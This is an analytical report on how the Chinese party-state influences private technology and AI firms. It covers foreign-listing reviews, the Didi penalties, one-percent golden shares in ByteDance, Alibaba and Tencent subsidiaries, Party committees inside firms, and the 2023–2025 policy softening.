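2. A preliminary review takes up to 30 working days, or 45 in a complex case. Other agencies then have 15 working days to comment. If they disagree, a special review generally takes up to 90 more, and the office can extend it.
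3. If the review clears the listing, the start-up applies to the foreign exchange and regulator.
4. Within three working days of that application, its main Chinese operating company files with the CSRC and discloses who its shareholders are.
5. The CSRC has 20 working days to complete the filing. Time spent waiting for extra documents or consulting other ministries does not count.
6. After listing, the company must report events such as a change of control or a foreign investigation to the CSRC within three working days.

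With a special review, the CAC stage alone could take 160 working days, or nearly eight months, even without a further extension. The real wait can also be much longer than the CSRC's 20-day limit. Caixin's figure for filings that involved VIEs was 475 days.

The CSRC rules also bar a company from listing abroad while it is under formal investigation for a suspected crime or major violation, so another agency can block a listing by opening a case, before proving any wrongdoing. A company that lists without filing faces a fine of only 1 million to 10 million yuan, but it would also have to consider that regulators might order its apps removed from app stores, as they did with Didi's.

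The CSRC said it was replacing licences with filings to make the system more transparent and predictable. The new system is clearer in one respect, because a company in Didi's position would now know whom to ask and could get an answer before selling shares. That answer can still depend on a broad judgement about national security, so it is hard for a venture fund to estimate when, or whether, it can sell its stake. The CSRC cleared the offshore-registered self-driving company Momenta for Hong Kong in June 2026, but by November it had told some law firms that it would not approve such listings, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026).

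### Data risk and the ignored request

The CAC was concerned about what a foreign government might learn from Didi's data, but it published no estimate of that risk. In Ant's case, regulators could show how much a bank would lose on a loan and how much capital Ant should hold against it.

The concern had some basis. In 2015 the state news agency Xinhua used Didi's data to compare traffic at government ministries and reported that the Ministry of Public Security was among the busiest. In December 2020 the United States passed a law to remove Chinese companies from its exchanges if they withheld audit papers from American regulators for three years. Thomas Gatley, an analyst at the research firm Gavekal, told Chandler and colleagues that Chinese regulators wanted to know about any weaknesses in Didi's data storage before American regulators gained access to the company.

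Other analysts doubted that the listing created much risk. Bruce Pang of the investment bank China Renaissance said the listing required some financial disclosure but did not oblige Didi to hand over all its data. Didi said it stored its Chinese users' data in China. None of the violations the CAC published involved giving data to American authorities, although the findings it withheld might have.

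Concern about data explains why officials would ask Didi to delay its listing. It explains less well why they announced the review on the third day of trading, when the data practices they later punished had already gone on for six years. Didi's reported decision to ignore their request better explains the timing, and perhaps the severity of the penalties. This explanation depends on unnamed sources and on an account of the warning that Didi disputed.

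The legal scholar Angela Zhang thought Didi might have underestimated the CAC because the agency had never acted this way before. The precedent Didi's case set for later founders was more relevant to AI developers than the lending rules imposed on Ant, since a popular chatbot can easily pass one million users. It gave founders a strong reason to settle matters with the CAC before listing abroad, but a much weaker reason to avoid expensive research. None of the published violations concerned Didi's investment in self-driving cars. That business may still have suffered, as Lu cited media reports from July 2022 that Didi had lost its licence to make the digital maps its self-driving division relied on.

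## One-percent state shares in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent subsidiaries

A golden share is a small state stake in a company, usually about 1%, that carries special rights, such as a board seat or a veto over certain decisions. Chinese officials call it a "special management share". Since 2020, investment companies linked to the CAC have bought 1% stakes in Chinese subsidiaries of Weibo, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The CAC punished Didi after the company reportedly went ahead with a listing against the regulator's wishes. An official on a company's board can learn about such a plan while the company is still discussing it.

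Governments elsewhere also use golden shares. These shares have become more common in cross-border takeovers, where they can let a government block a company from selling assets or moving its headquarters, according to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026). In Chinese internet companies, the strongest known rights attached to golden shares concern what the public can read and watch.

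### How a golden share works

Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, has published unusually clear terms because its New York listing requires it to describe its ownership to investors. Its Cayman Islands holding company controls the Chinese operating company, Weimeng, through contracts in a VIE structure. Weimeng holds Weibo's internet licences and domain names, and on paper four employees of Weibo and its parent company own almost all of Weimeng.

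In April 2020 a company called WangTouTongDa paid 10.7 million yuan (about $1.5 million) for the other 1%, according to Weibo's annual report for 2025. WangTouTongDa belongs to the China Internet Investment Fund, which the CAC and the finance ministry set up in 2017 with an initial 30 billion yuan. Its stake in Weimeng comes with these rights:

- It appoints one of Weimeng's three directors.
- It can veto certain matters related to content.
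- It can veto certain future fundraising by Weimeng.
- It has the usual economic rights of a 1% owner, such as a share of any dividends.

A private investor who bought 1% of a company would normally get only the economic rights and 1% of the shareholder votes. The board seat and the vetoes require special terms, which can be written into the company's articles of association or into a separate shareholder agreement that outsiders may never see.

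The price valued the whole of Weimeng at about 1.07 billion yuan, or roughly $150 million. This seemingly very low valuation does not prove that Weibo had to sell at a discount, because the state investor owns 1% of what remains after the contracts pass substantially all of the VIEs' economic benefits to another Weibo subsidiary. In 2025, Weibo's VIEs and their subsidiaries brought in about 86% of its $1.76 billion revenue, and the other subsidiary collected $652 million in service fees from them.

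The state investor never signed those contracts. Weibo can vote the employees' shares and buy them when Chinese law allows, but it cannot do either with the state's 1%. Weibo told investors that it still controls Weimeng.

### From media reform to private platforms

The policy began as a way to reduce state ownership. Xi Jinping's 2013 reform agenda proposed special management shares so that the state could sell majority stakes in media and other firms to private investors while keeping some control (Wei, 2023, *China's New Way to Control Its Biggest Companies*, The Wall Street Journal). Officials later used the same kind of shares to give the state a stake in companies that were already private.

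The new use took shape in 2016, when China's media regulator advised state groups buying these shares to demand a stake of at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content, according to The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023), a Financial Times report. Authorities also began to discuss taking stakes in online media companies in return for licences to expand. In May 2017 the CAC ordered online news services to adopt the special management system, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a study by a company that analyses corporate records.

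Between 2018 and 2022, government entities took 1% stakes in Weibo, the news and content companies 36Kr and Qutoutiao, and the short-video company Kuaishou, Laura He wrote for CNN in *China still wants to control Big Tech. It's just pulling different strings*. In 2022 the city-run Beijing Radio and Television Station, rather than the CAC's fund, bought 1% of Kuaishou's main Chinese subsidiary. The subsidiary then appointed a director with the same name as a former executive at one of the station's subsidiaries.

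Kuaishou said the broadcaster had no veto over its business, according to a Reuters report that Sayari cites. Weibo's investor does have vetoes, so 1% stakes may not all carry the same powers.

### ByteDance, April 2021

On 30 April 2021 a company called WangTouZhongWen bought 1% of Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main Chinese operating company. BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board of ByteDance* (2021) lists the buyer's three state owners as the China Internet Investment Fund, the national broadcaster China Media Group and the Beijing city government's investment arm.

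The state paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, for its 1% stake in the ByteDance subsidiary. Corporate records cited in Nikkei Asia's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* show that the subsidiary had raised its registered capital, the amount its owners formally commit to the company, from 10 million to 200 million yuan, so the state paid exactly 1% of the new total. Nobody seems to have tried to estimate the market value of the business, which ran the short-video app Douyin, with more than 600 million users, and the news app Toutiao.

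ByteDance said that the subsidiary had to accept a special management share to obtain licences for its social media apps. Refusing would have put two of its most important Chinese products at risk. According to a person cited by BusinessLIVE, ByteDance negotiated for the state to buy into the Beijing company instead of the holding company that also owned the overseas businesses, including TikTok.

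The state investor nominated Wu Shugang, a Party official, as one of the subsidiary's three directors. Wu had headed the CAC division that supervised online commentary. The Financial Times obtained the company's charter and bylaws, which gave Wu a say in several business decisions:

- business strategy and investment plans
- mergers and acquisitions
- the allocation of profits
- the choice and pay of the group's top three executives

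The other two directors could outvote Wu on some issues, though The Irish Times does not specify which. Wu had more power over content. Nobody could appoint or dismiss the editor in chief, who oversees censorship, without Wu's approval. Wu could also chair a "content safety committee" or choose its chair, and could call a board meeting at any time.

People close to the subsidiary similarly told Wei that the state's director could veto content on Douyin and other apps but had an ordinary vote on staffing, pay and investment. By March 2023 the CAC's director on the board was an official from its bureau for data security and algorithm governance. That official's background is closer to AI than Wu's, but expertise does not expand the director's powers under the charter.

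ByteDance renamed the subsidiary Beijing Douyin Information Service in 2022. In March 2023 it published a corporate structure chart showing "China State-Owned Enterprises" with a 1% stake in the subsidiary (Oreskovic, 2023, *ByteDance releases first public update to corporate structure since 2020*). The subsidiary sits under the Hong Kong-based Douyin Group and has contracts with the Cayman parent. ByteDance said the subsidiary had never been the parent company.

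The subsidiary's known work is in licences, publishing, news and video. A separate company, Beijing ByteDance Network Technology, holds patents on technologies used across ByteDance's products, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming relinquishes another corporate role*. This suggests that at least some of ByteDance's technical assets are outside the company the state invested in. Patent ownership does not establish which company develops ByteDance's AI models, since a patent's owner need not employ the researchers.

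Content and AI are also harder to separate than they were in 2021, because chatbots such as Doubao produce text for the public and the CAC regulates them partly as content services. If ByteDance runs a chatbot through the Douyin subsidiary, the state's director may have a say in its output, but the known powers over content would not cover how much ByteDance spends on training the next model.

### Alibaba and Tencent, 2023

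A subsidiary of the China Internet Investment Fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology on 4 January 2023, in the same week that Jack Ma gave up control of Ant. Guangzhou Lujiao is part of Alibaba's digital media business, and its holdings include the browser company UCWeb and the video-streaming site Youku.

Two people involved told the Financial Times that the CAC wanted tighter control over content at UCWeb and Youku. Guangzhou Lujiao also appointed a new director, Zhou Mo, who has the same name as a mid-level CAC official. The two are probably the same person, given the matching name and the timing, but the corporate records do not confirm it.

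The ownership stake and the appointment of a director are on record, but Zhou's powers are not. They may resemble Wu's, because the media regulator's 2016 advice called for both a board seat and content review, but Kuaishou's denial of a veto makes this less certain. The reported purpose of the stake does not concern Alibaba's AI and cloud computing business.

Tencent was still negotiating in January 2023. A person close to the company told the Financial Times that Tencent wanted a government entity from its home city of Shenzhen to buy the stake, instead of the CAC's Beijing-based fund. Executives at the video company Bilibili were pushing for a buyer from Shanghai. Both companies may have expected a local government to be an easier partner.

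In October 2023, Wangtou Zhicheng, another company owned by the China Internet Investment Fund, acquired 1% of Tencent's subsidiary Shenzhen Yayue Technology. Tencent had reportedly wanted a different buyer. According to The Standard, Wangtou Zhicheng invested 600,000 yuan (HK$641,772), which implies a value of 60 million yuan for the whole subsidiary. Tencent itself is worth far more, since its businesses include the messaging app WeChat and the world's largest video game company.

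It is unclear what Yayue does or what rights the state received, so the purchase shows only that the CAC's fund owns a stake in one Tencent company, not that an official has any say over WeChat or Tencent's AI research. Before the deal, a person close to Tencent told Wei that such an investment would not affect the group's global business.

The state paid a total of 2.6 million yuan for its stakes in the ByteDance and Tencent subsidiaries, about one three-thousandth of its fine on Didi. Golden shares cost the party-state almost nothing, so the number of firms with one depends mainly on how many firms officials choose to include.

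### Does 1% amount to control?

The state's ByteDance stake is in a Chinese subsidiary, and TikTok belongs to a different branch of the group. American politicians have nonetheless treated the stake as proof of control. At a congressional hearing in March 2023, Representative Dan Crenshaw asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, whether the Party controlled TikTok. Chew said no. According to The Wire China, Crenshaw replied that the Chinese government held golden shares in TikTok's parent company.

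*TikTok, ByteDance, and their ties to the Chinese Communist Party*, submitted to an Australian Senate inquiry by Lee, Luttrell and colleagues (2023), argues that the party-state had extended its ties into ByteDance so far that the company could no longer accurately be called private. Its evidence includes the state's one-percent "golden share" in a ByteDance subsidiary, export restrictions, cybersecurity reviews and Party members in key executive positions. It also argues that Douyin and TikTok share staff and technology, so the legal boundary between the Chinese subsidiary and the rest of the group matters less than it appears to.

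ByteDance responded that the subsidiary held licences for Douyin and Toutiao and had "no ownership, visibility or input into ByteDance's global operations". According to Euronews, ByteDance had told Reuters in 2021 that the subsidiary related only to some of its video and information platforms in China.

ByteDance is right about where the stake sits, but its answer is incomplete. An official with power over senior staff in Beijing could influence colleagues who also work on overseas products, without using any formal rights. But most of the pressure that Lee and colleagues describe would remain if the state sold its 1%. Chinese regulators could still restrict technology exports, open a cybersecurity review or summon ByteDance's executives. Jeffrey Towson, a former professor at Peking University, similarly told Nikkei Asia that control of Chinese media does not require ownership.

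People involved in policy discussions told Wei that the government bought the ByteDance stake partly to gain a say in the future of TikTok's recommendation algorithm, a broader purpose than the company has given. The Trump administration had earlier tried to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. But as far as is known, the state's director has one vote in three on mergers and acquisitions by a Chinese subsidiary, and it is unclear how the director could use that vote to stop a different ByteDance company from selling the algorithm. Export controls are a more direct way to block such a sale because they apply regardless of which company owns the technology.

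The evidence therefore suggests that the state has control over content in ByteDance's Chinese subsidiary and something closer to supervision over its business decisions. Supervision is still useful to the party-state, because new technology companies are "a black box" to it, according to Ivan Platonov, an analyst at the research firm EqualOcean. A director who attends quarterly board meetings sees investment plans early and can report concerns to the CAC. The other directors know this, so they may drop a plan they could have approved two votes to one. No public record shows whether or how often this happens.

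Alex Capri, a research fellow at the Hinrich Foundation, told CNN that golden shares were meant to embed the Party in the "nerve-centers" of China's most important content companies. The state's rights over ByteDance's editor in chief and content committee fit that description well. For Alibaba and Tencent, the claim rests largely on inference because the terms of their golden shares are not public.

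### Effects on firms and on AI research

The Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* called selling a golden share an apparent win for both sides, since the government gains oversight and the company might avoid trouble with regulators. The protection has clear limits, though. After the state bought into Weimeng, the market regulator fined another Weibo affiliate 500,000 yuan three times in 2021 and 2022 for failing to report mergers. The CAC also had representatives of two ByteDance apps summoned over missing AI labels, years after it gained a director at the Beijing subsidiary. These cases were minor, so they don't show whether a golden share makes a severe penalty less likely.

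Investors have some reason to dislike the stakes. Many of the companies depend on foreign capital, and their shareholders worry about getting caught between the Chinese state and American investment restrictions. Tencent's shares fell 2.9% in one day at about the time the Yayue stake was reported, according to The Standard. It is unclear how much of the fall was due to the stake, particularly as investors had known since January that Tencent was discussing one.

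Academic research offers little help in understanding what happens when a CAC official joins the board of an unlisted subsidiary. *Governance by One Lot Shares* studies a policy experiment in which a quasi-official investor held a tiny number of shares in Chinese listed companies, with the aim of protecting small shareholders from dominant owners. Its results would be a poor guide here because the scheme had a different purpose and involved listed companies rather than their unlisted subsidiaries.

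The Weibo state investor's veto over certain fundraising is the known right most relevant to a company considering a bet on AGI. An AI start-up with the same clause might need a state investor's consent before raising money for a large training run. ByteDance's state director has a say in investment plans at only one subsidiary, and the group could pay for chips and researchers through another. Neither case shows officials using these powers to stop AI spending.

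The China Internet Investment Fund has also invested in AI companies, including SenseTime, known for image recognition. According to the Oman Observer, SenseTime was one of more than 40 technology firms in the fund's portfolio, and most of these investments did not appear to involve golden shares. A state fund also has a voting stake in DeepSeek.

It is uncertain whether officials took new golden shares in AI subsidiaries in 2025 or 2026. Chinese corporate records do not label these shares, so Sayari suggests looking for a combination of a stake of around 1%, a state owner further up the ownership chain, and a new director with links to a regulator or state media. Even a confirmed match would show only that the state had bought a stake. To know whether the state could block a funding round or a research plan, an outsider would also need to see the company's articles of association and any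 shareholder agreement.

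## Party committees inside private technology firms

A Party organisation is a branch or committee of Communist Party members inside a workplace. Party rules call for one wherever at least three members work, so most large private firms in China have one. Unlike a golden share, a Party organisation requires no state investment.

### What the rules require

The three-member threshold comes from the Party's constitution, which also lists the duties of a Party organisation within a firm. In a private firm, the organisation must carry out Party policy, oversee the firm's compliance with the law, lead the trade union and promote the firm's healthy development. In a state-owned firm, it also takes part in major business decisions. Almén and Carlsson (2025) note in *The Chinese Communist Party's influence over businesses* that these duties do not depend on the number of members. A large committee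 in a private firm therefore has no more formal authority over the business than a small branch.

The Party constitution binds Party members and Party bodies but not companies, a gap that state law partly fills. Since 1993 the Company Law has required companies to set up Party organisations in line with the Party constitution and to provide the necessary conditions for their activities. The law gives these organisations no role in running a private company. Its latest revision goes further for state-owned firms. Zeng (2026), in *From Party Policy to Law*, calls the revision a milestone because it wrote the Party's existing role in governing those firms into statute.

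In September 2020 the Party's Central Committee issued an opinion on "United Front work" in the private economy. United Front work is the Party's effort to win over influential people and groups outside its own ranks. CSIS's *The General Office of the CCP Central Committee Issued Opinions*, a translation by a Washington think tank, shows that the opinion tells Party departments to do the following:

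- strengthen Party organisations in private firms
- build up a core of business people who are "reliable and useful at critical moments", with some preference for high-tech and other strategic industries
- recruit outstanding entrepreneurs into the Party, approaching them directly if their firm has no Party organisation
- guide firms to explore a "modern enterprise system with Chinese characteristics"

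The last phrase worried foreign businesses. Xi had used a version of it for state-owned firms, where it means building the Party into corporate governance. But the opinion is a set of instructions to officials, mostly to guide and encourage firms. Shortly afterwards Ye Qing, a vice-chairman of the official business federation, went much further, calling for Party organisations in private firms to control personnel decisions, monitor behaviour and carry out audits. Ye also asked the Party to clarify its role in these firms' governance, which suggests that the opinion had not settled that role.

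A private firm with three Party members has to accept a Party organisation and support its activities. The firm can still decide whether its directors consult the organisation and whether to mention it in the articles of association, which Chinese law makes binding on the company. According to Almén and Carlsson, the analyst Scott Livingston has discussed whether the Party might press private firms to write its role into their articles.

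### What a Party organisation does

Much of the committees' visible work is social. Events with an official political theme can in practice be sports days, song contests, sightseeing trips or blind dates. Many business owners feared losing authority, so the Party has presented its organisations as a kind of human resources department that looks after employees, mediates disputes and helps with hiring. During a safety overhaul in 2018, Didi planned to hire more Party members as role models for customer service, which Almén and Carlsson also see as an attempt to placate the authorities.

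Party organisations also report to higher Party bodies. The owner of a small Swedish company in China told Almén and Carlsson that about a third of the staff were Party members. The company had formed a Party organisation because the staff and the local Party committee wanted one. The owner had not seen it influence any important decision, but did not know what it told the local committee.

In a state-owned firm that has adopted the full set of Party rules, the board must consult the Party committee before deciding whether to build an expensive data centre. In an ordinary private firm, the chief executive can take the plan straight to the board. Party members on the staff may hear about the plan and report it, but they have no right to delay it unless the firm has given them one.

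According to a 2021 report by the Party's Organisation Department, 64% of Party committee secretaries in private firms hold senior management posts. A secretary who is also a manager is unlikely to obstruct the chief executive, but gives local officials a regular contact who knows the company's plans.

### How many firms have one

Estimates of the share of private firms with a Party organisation differ partly because they cover different firms. MacroPolo's *Party Committees in the Private Sector* uses an official survey of 3,973 private firms, of which 48.3% had a Party organisation in 2018, up from 35.6% of those surveyed in 2012. Among firms without one, 84% said they employed too few Party members. The Organisation Department put the share much higher, at 73.1%, in 2017, possibly because it left out firms with no Party members.

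Large private firms are much more likely than small ones to have Party organisations. According to the business federation's 2019 report, 92.4% of China's 500 largest private firms had them. This figure is a better guide to the platform companies than the survey average.

More recent totals are harder to use because officials may have changed how they count. The Organisation Department counted 1.6 million Party organisations in companies of all kinds in 2023, down from the 1.87 million it reported in 2017, but Almén and Carlsson found no reports of private firms disbanding theirs.

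AI start-ups are much smaller than the top 500, but many probably pass the threshold. About 6.6% of China's population belonged to the Party when MacroPolo wrote. At that rate, a start-up with 200 employees would have about 13 Party members. The duty to form a Party organisation therefore very likely applies to DeepSeek, Zhipu and SenseTime, although this does not show how active any such organisation is.

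### Party members among AI leaders

The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*, published in February 2025, profiles 52 leading figures and marks the Party members, of whom WireScreen counted seven. Four are officials, and two are scientists who have led state-backed laboratories. The only company executive is Liu Qingfeng, chief executive of iFlytek, which makes speech-recognition tools and the SparkDesk language model.

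That is one marked member among 29 people from technology companies. The Wire China did not mark DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, Zhipu's chief executive Zhang Peng or SenseTime's Xu Li, but a missing mark does not prove that someone is not a Party member. Jack Ma was already one of China's most famous businessmen when a state newspaper revealed in 2018 that he was one.

Party membership is a poor measure of a founder's political access. Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the AI start-up Baichuan, has sat in China's parliament, though The Wire China does not identify him as a Party member. A firm can also have a Party organisation without its founder joining, since any three Party members among its employees are enough.

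### What companies wrote into their charters

The best evidence on formal power comes from company charters (articles of association). In 2015 the Party began requiring state-owned firms to write its role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, searched the disclosures of all 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen and recorded which of ten model provisions each had adopted by the end of 2018.

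About 10% of the state-owned firms had not complied. Some met resistance from shareholders, whose approval requires a two-thirds majority. Tianjin Real Estate Development lost its vote in January 2017 and won a second one that May. A related study reported opposition from outside shareholders and from managers of state-owned firms (Oxford Law Blogs, 2021).

Nearly 6% of the private firms adopted some of the ten provisions, although the policy did not apply to private firms. The table covers six of the provisions and shows how often the adopting firms included each one.

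| Provision | State-owned adopters | Private adopters |
|---|---:|---:|
| The firm sets up a Party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% |
| The firm pays for Party activities | 90.3% | 80.0% |
| The board consults the committee before major decisions | 74.4% | 36.6% |
| Managers consult the committee before major decisions | 41.4% | 13.8% |
| The Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| The chairman is also the Party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% |

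These percentages cover only firms that amended their charters. Few private firms did, so only about 2% of all listed private firms had a rule requiring the board to consult the Party committee. Lin and Milhaupt concluded that private firms mostly used the amendments to show loyalty without giving the Party an established role in governance.

They also found that private firms were more likely to adopt provisions if a director or the chief executive had held a mid-level or higher government or Party post. This fits their explanation but doesn't show who started the process. A well-connected director might have proposed the amendment to please officials, or officials might have found it easier to ask a firm where they knew someone.

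The study doesn't cover companies listed only in Hong Kong or New York. Chen and Lin (2021) concluded that managers had been unwilling to accept political interference, especially in companies registered outside China. Alibaba and Tencent have offshore parent companies, so their Party organisations may have even less formal power over the group than the table suggests.

### Effects on innovation and profits

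Research on how Party organisations affect private firms has produced mixed results. Almén and Carlsson review studies that link them to more innovation, better social insurance and more stable jobs. One of these studies, by Zheng, Xie and Yuan, found that privately controlled listed companies with a Party organisation did less "earnings management", the use of accounting choices to make results look better, between 2004 and 2015. The effect was stronger when the chief executive was a Party member.

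Almén and Carlsson take this research as strong evidence that the Party influences private firms, even when the firms benefit. The accounting result supports this view fairly well, since a Party organisation that reports to higher officials could plausibly make managers more careful. The link with innovation is harder to interpret because larger firms are more likely to have a Party organisation and may also have more money for research.

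A 2024 working paper by Zhang and Liu, covering 2013 to 2020, found that the profitability of listed private companies fell significantly after the state acquired a stake of more than 5%. It fell further in firms that had no Party branch before the state invested. Zhang and Liu think new Party organisations were part of the reason, because firms may have had to pay staff to work on Party affairs full-time. But state investment also brought other changes, including higher taxes and fewer productive workers, so the effect of the Party organisations alone is uncertain.

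None of these results shows whether Party organisations make firms more or less willing to bet on AGI. The innovation finding counts against the idea that they generally stifle research, while the profitability finding suggests that they could leave a firm with less money to spend on AGI.

### Command channel or signal of loyalty

American politicians have often treated Party committees as a way for the Party to command firms. A congressional investigation of the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE cited experts who agreed that the Party used these committees to influence and monitor firms. Hawes (2022) discusses this view in *Has the Communist Party of China increased its control over private corporations* and disputes it in a book published the same year. He argues that a Party branch is not evidence of Party control, because branch members depend on the company for their pay and so have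 good reason to put the company's interests first. He also argues that the entrepreneur benefits more from the relationship than the Party does.

Research has found that Party membership helps entrepreneurs get bank loans, and other studies link political connections to a better chance of listing on Chinese exchanges and winning commercial lawsuits. The 2020 opinion also offers selected entrepreneurs seats in legislatures and advisory bodies. Before choosing them, officials must consult the Party organisation in the entrepreneur's company. A founder who wants a seat therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with that organisation, even if it has no say over the business.

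Public displays of loyalty have also become more common. Mueller's *The Party and the Firm* measures how closely companies' language follows the Party's and finds a significant rise over time, especially among state-owned firms and in strategic sectors. An earlier version of this research found that more than 27% of listed firms mentioned Xi Jinping by 2021. Praising Xi in an annual report requires little of a company, so it is weak evidence that the company has changed its plans.

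The charter evidence favours Hawes's view for the years it covers, but it ends in 2018, a year before the central authorities first formally called on private firms to build up their Party organisations. It also measures only formal rights. Zheng, Xie and Yuan compare a firm's Party organisation to a "nerve ending" of the Party because it reports regularly to the level above, which it can do without any power over the board.

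AI developers may also attract more attention than most private firms. One person told Almén and Carlsson that if a company began developing something critical, its Party organisation would probably grow suddenly. Even then, officials who wanted to stop a project would have more direct tools, such as summoning the founder or holding up a share sale. A Party organisation would be more useful for learning about the project early enough to use those tools.

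## The softening toward private technology firms from 2023

The party-state kept its golden shares and Party organisations in private firms, but from 2022 its leaders treated those firms more warmly. In March 2021, during the crackdown, a leadership meeting on platform companies called for stronger regulation and an end to the "disorderly expansion of capital", according to a translation by Pekingnology. It also promised to give equal weight to development and regulation, so the later change was partly one of emphasis. By July 2023 the leadership was offering to help platforms create jobs, expand consumption and compete abroad.

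### The reversal step by step

In an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*, Angela Zhang dated the first clear signals of easing to early 2022. A guideline that April on unifying the domestic market set the goal of cultivating "digital platform enterprises with global influence", according to PYMNTS's *Antitrust Regulation Insight*. Agencies continued with the cases they had already opened, and the CAC fined Didi that July.

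At the end of 2022 the leadership turned to reviving the economy. On 14 December Xinhua published a plan to expand domestic demand through 2035, which CSET translated as *Outline of the Plan for the Strategy to Expand Domestic Demand (2022-2035)* (2023). A month later the CAC let Didi register new users again.

Much of the public reassurance came in July 2023. The NDRC held meetings about private firms' concerns on 3, 10 and 17 July, according to China Daily. Regulators ended Ant's rectification with a fine on 7 July. Premier Li Qiang met eight private companies on 12 July, and the softened rules on generative AI came out the next day. On 17 July the statistics bureau reported disappointing growth and record youth unemployment. Two days later the Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published a 31-point plan for the private economy. No official document ranks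 higher than one these two bodies issue together, according to Pekingnology's *New Top Document Promoting China's Private Economy*.

Tencent's founder, Pony Ma, praised the plan in an article for the national broadcaster's blog. He had little to gain from criticising it in public, so his praise is weak evidence that founders felt safer.

Xi Jinping met private business leaders, including Jack Ma, on 17 February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment sees invitations to such meetings as a response to DeepSeek's R1, which had given China's leaders new confidence in the country's AI. A speaker quoted in RTHK's *New private sector law must rollout gradually* (2025) called the meeting "a pretty clear signal" of official support. Ma's presence strengthened the signal, because the crackdown had begun soon after a speech he gave in 2020.

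By then legislators were working on the Private Economy Promotion Law, a law to protect private firms. The government had published a draft in October 2024, and the national legislature's standing committee reviewed the bill three times before adopting it on 30 April 2025, according to NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Promoting the Private Economy* (2025). The law took effect on 20 May.

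Founders had heard similar promises before. The South China Morning Post noted that the central government issued a 36-point plan in 2005 to open more markets to private firms. In 2018, after calls to abolish private ownership had gained support, leaders met with prominent entrepreneurs to reassure them, two years before the platform crackdown began.

### What the plan and the law oblige the state to do

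The 31-point plan tells officials to end selective law enforcement, give firms time to adapt to new policies, and spare first-time offenders who promptly correct minor breaches. It also encourages private firms to spend more on research, invest in data centres and take on national science projects.

A firm cannot sue an official for ignoring the plan. Pekingnology describes documents of this kind as marching orders for Party and state bodies, which must then change their own rules to match. Suppose a city makes an AI start-up open a local branch before it can sell its services there. The plan's first point tells local governments not to create such barriers, and the founder can quote it in a complaint. But the plan does not specify who decides whether the requirement is a barrier, or what happens if it is. The founder has to find a more specific rule or wait for the city to change its rules.

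The Private Economy Promotion Law turned some of these instructions into legal duties. Its 78 articles include the following:

- Officials should listen to firms when they write rules that closely affect business, and must allow any necessary time to adjust.
- New rules generally cannot apply to past conduct.
- Penalties must fit the seriousness of the offence.
- Authorities that seize assets must distinguish the founder's property from the company's.
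- Officials must not use criminal or administrative powers to interfere unlawfully in commercial disputes, or abuse their powers by policing firms in other regions for profit.
- Local governments must keep their contracts with firms and the promises they lawfully make to them. If the public interest requires a change, they must compensate firms for their losses.
- The state supports capable private firms in leading major national research projects, and opens large state research facilities to them.

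Firms can go to court over some of these duties. If authorities accuse a company of breaking the law or freeze its assets, it may complain, ask for an administrative review or sue. If an unlawful seizure causes losses, the authorities must pay compensation, and the officials responsible may face discipline.

Specialists disagree about how much the law adds. *A Great Leap Forward* (Xu 2025) calls it a structural reform that places the private economy within the constitutional order. The state broadcaster CGTN (2025) similarly argued that fair competition had become a legal right that firms could assert.

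In *China's New Private Economy Promotion Law* (2025), Jamie Horsley is more sceptical and finds little new in the law's substance. For example, the law bans unlawful fees and fines, but firms could already sue over these under the Administrative Litigation Law. The final version dropped the second draft's requirement that governments report regularly to legislatures on their efforts to promote the private economy. Horsley also cites a Chinese expert's point that private firms rarely sue because they want to stay on good terms with their regulators.

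Evidence from the law's first months supports the sceptics. The Diplomat (2025) reported in May that many local governments short of money were still changing contracts or refusing to pay. The Caixin commentary *China's New Law for Private Business Needs Judicial Teeth* (2025) warned that the law's standards were less clear than those of older statutes and that courts needed official guidance on applying them. Rui Meng, an economist in Shanghai, was more hopeful, telling the South China Morning Post that entrepreneurs could make better use of the law in court, especially against local governments. Local legislation may also help, since firms usually deal with local rules from day to day. Shanghai Municipality (2026) has issued its own regulations under the law.

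The law would probably have done little for the main targets of the crackdown. It does not restrict regulatory interviews like the one that helped stop Ant's listing, and the draft lending rules already gave firms time to adjust. Its ban on retroactive rules would have added little in Didi's case, because another statute already banned them. The new law also covers only businesses established in China under Chinese control, so it does not appear to protect a Cayman holding company like Didi's.

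Horsley gives the example of July 2021, when the government ordered online tutoring companies to become non-profits, wiping out billions of dollars in market value. The law's promise of compensation seems to apply only where officials made a specific commitment to a specific firm. If policy towards a whole industry suddenly changed, which an AI developer might fear most, investors would still bear the loss.

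### Powers withdrawn and powers kept

Regulators eased some requirements and ended some special measures against particular firms, but they kept the main powers behind the crackdown and expanded several of them while the official tone was softening.

| Power | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| App removals and the ban on new users at Didi | The CAC lifted both in January 2023 but can impose such measures again |
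| Special rectification of Ant | Regulators returned to ordinary supervision in July 2023 |
| Licences for generative AI services | From late 2023 many firms could register with a local CAC office instead |
| Antitrust enforcement | The 2025 law confirms it |
| Control over private investment | The 2023 plan calls for a "traffic light" system for capital, and the 2025 law tells the state to "regulate and guide" it |
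| Party organisations in private firms | The 2025 law confirms their role in giving political guidance |
| Review of foreign listings | The securities regulator added its filing system in March 2023 |
| Golden shares | The CAC's fund bought into an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023 and a Tencent subsidiary that October |

A state investor bought a stake in a Tencent subsidiary three months after the 31-point plan, so the leadership evidently saw no conflict between encouraging a platform company and having the state invest in one of its subsidiaries. The plan calls for Party leadership "in all aspects" of work on the private economy. The 2025 law goes further, requiring private firms and the people who run them to support that leadership.

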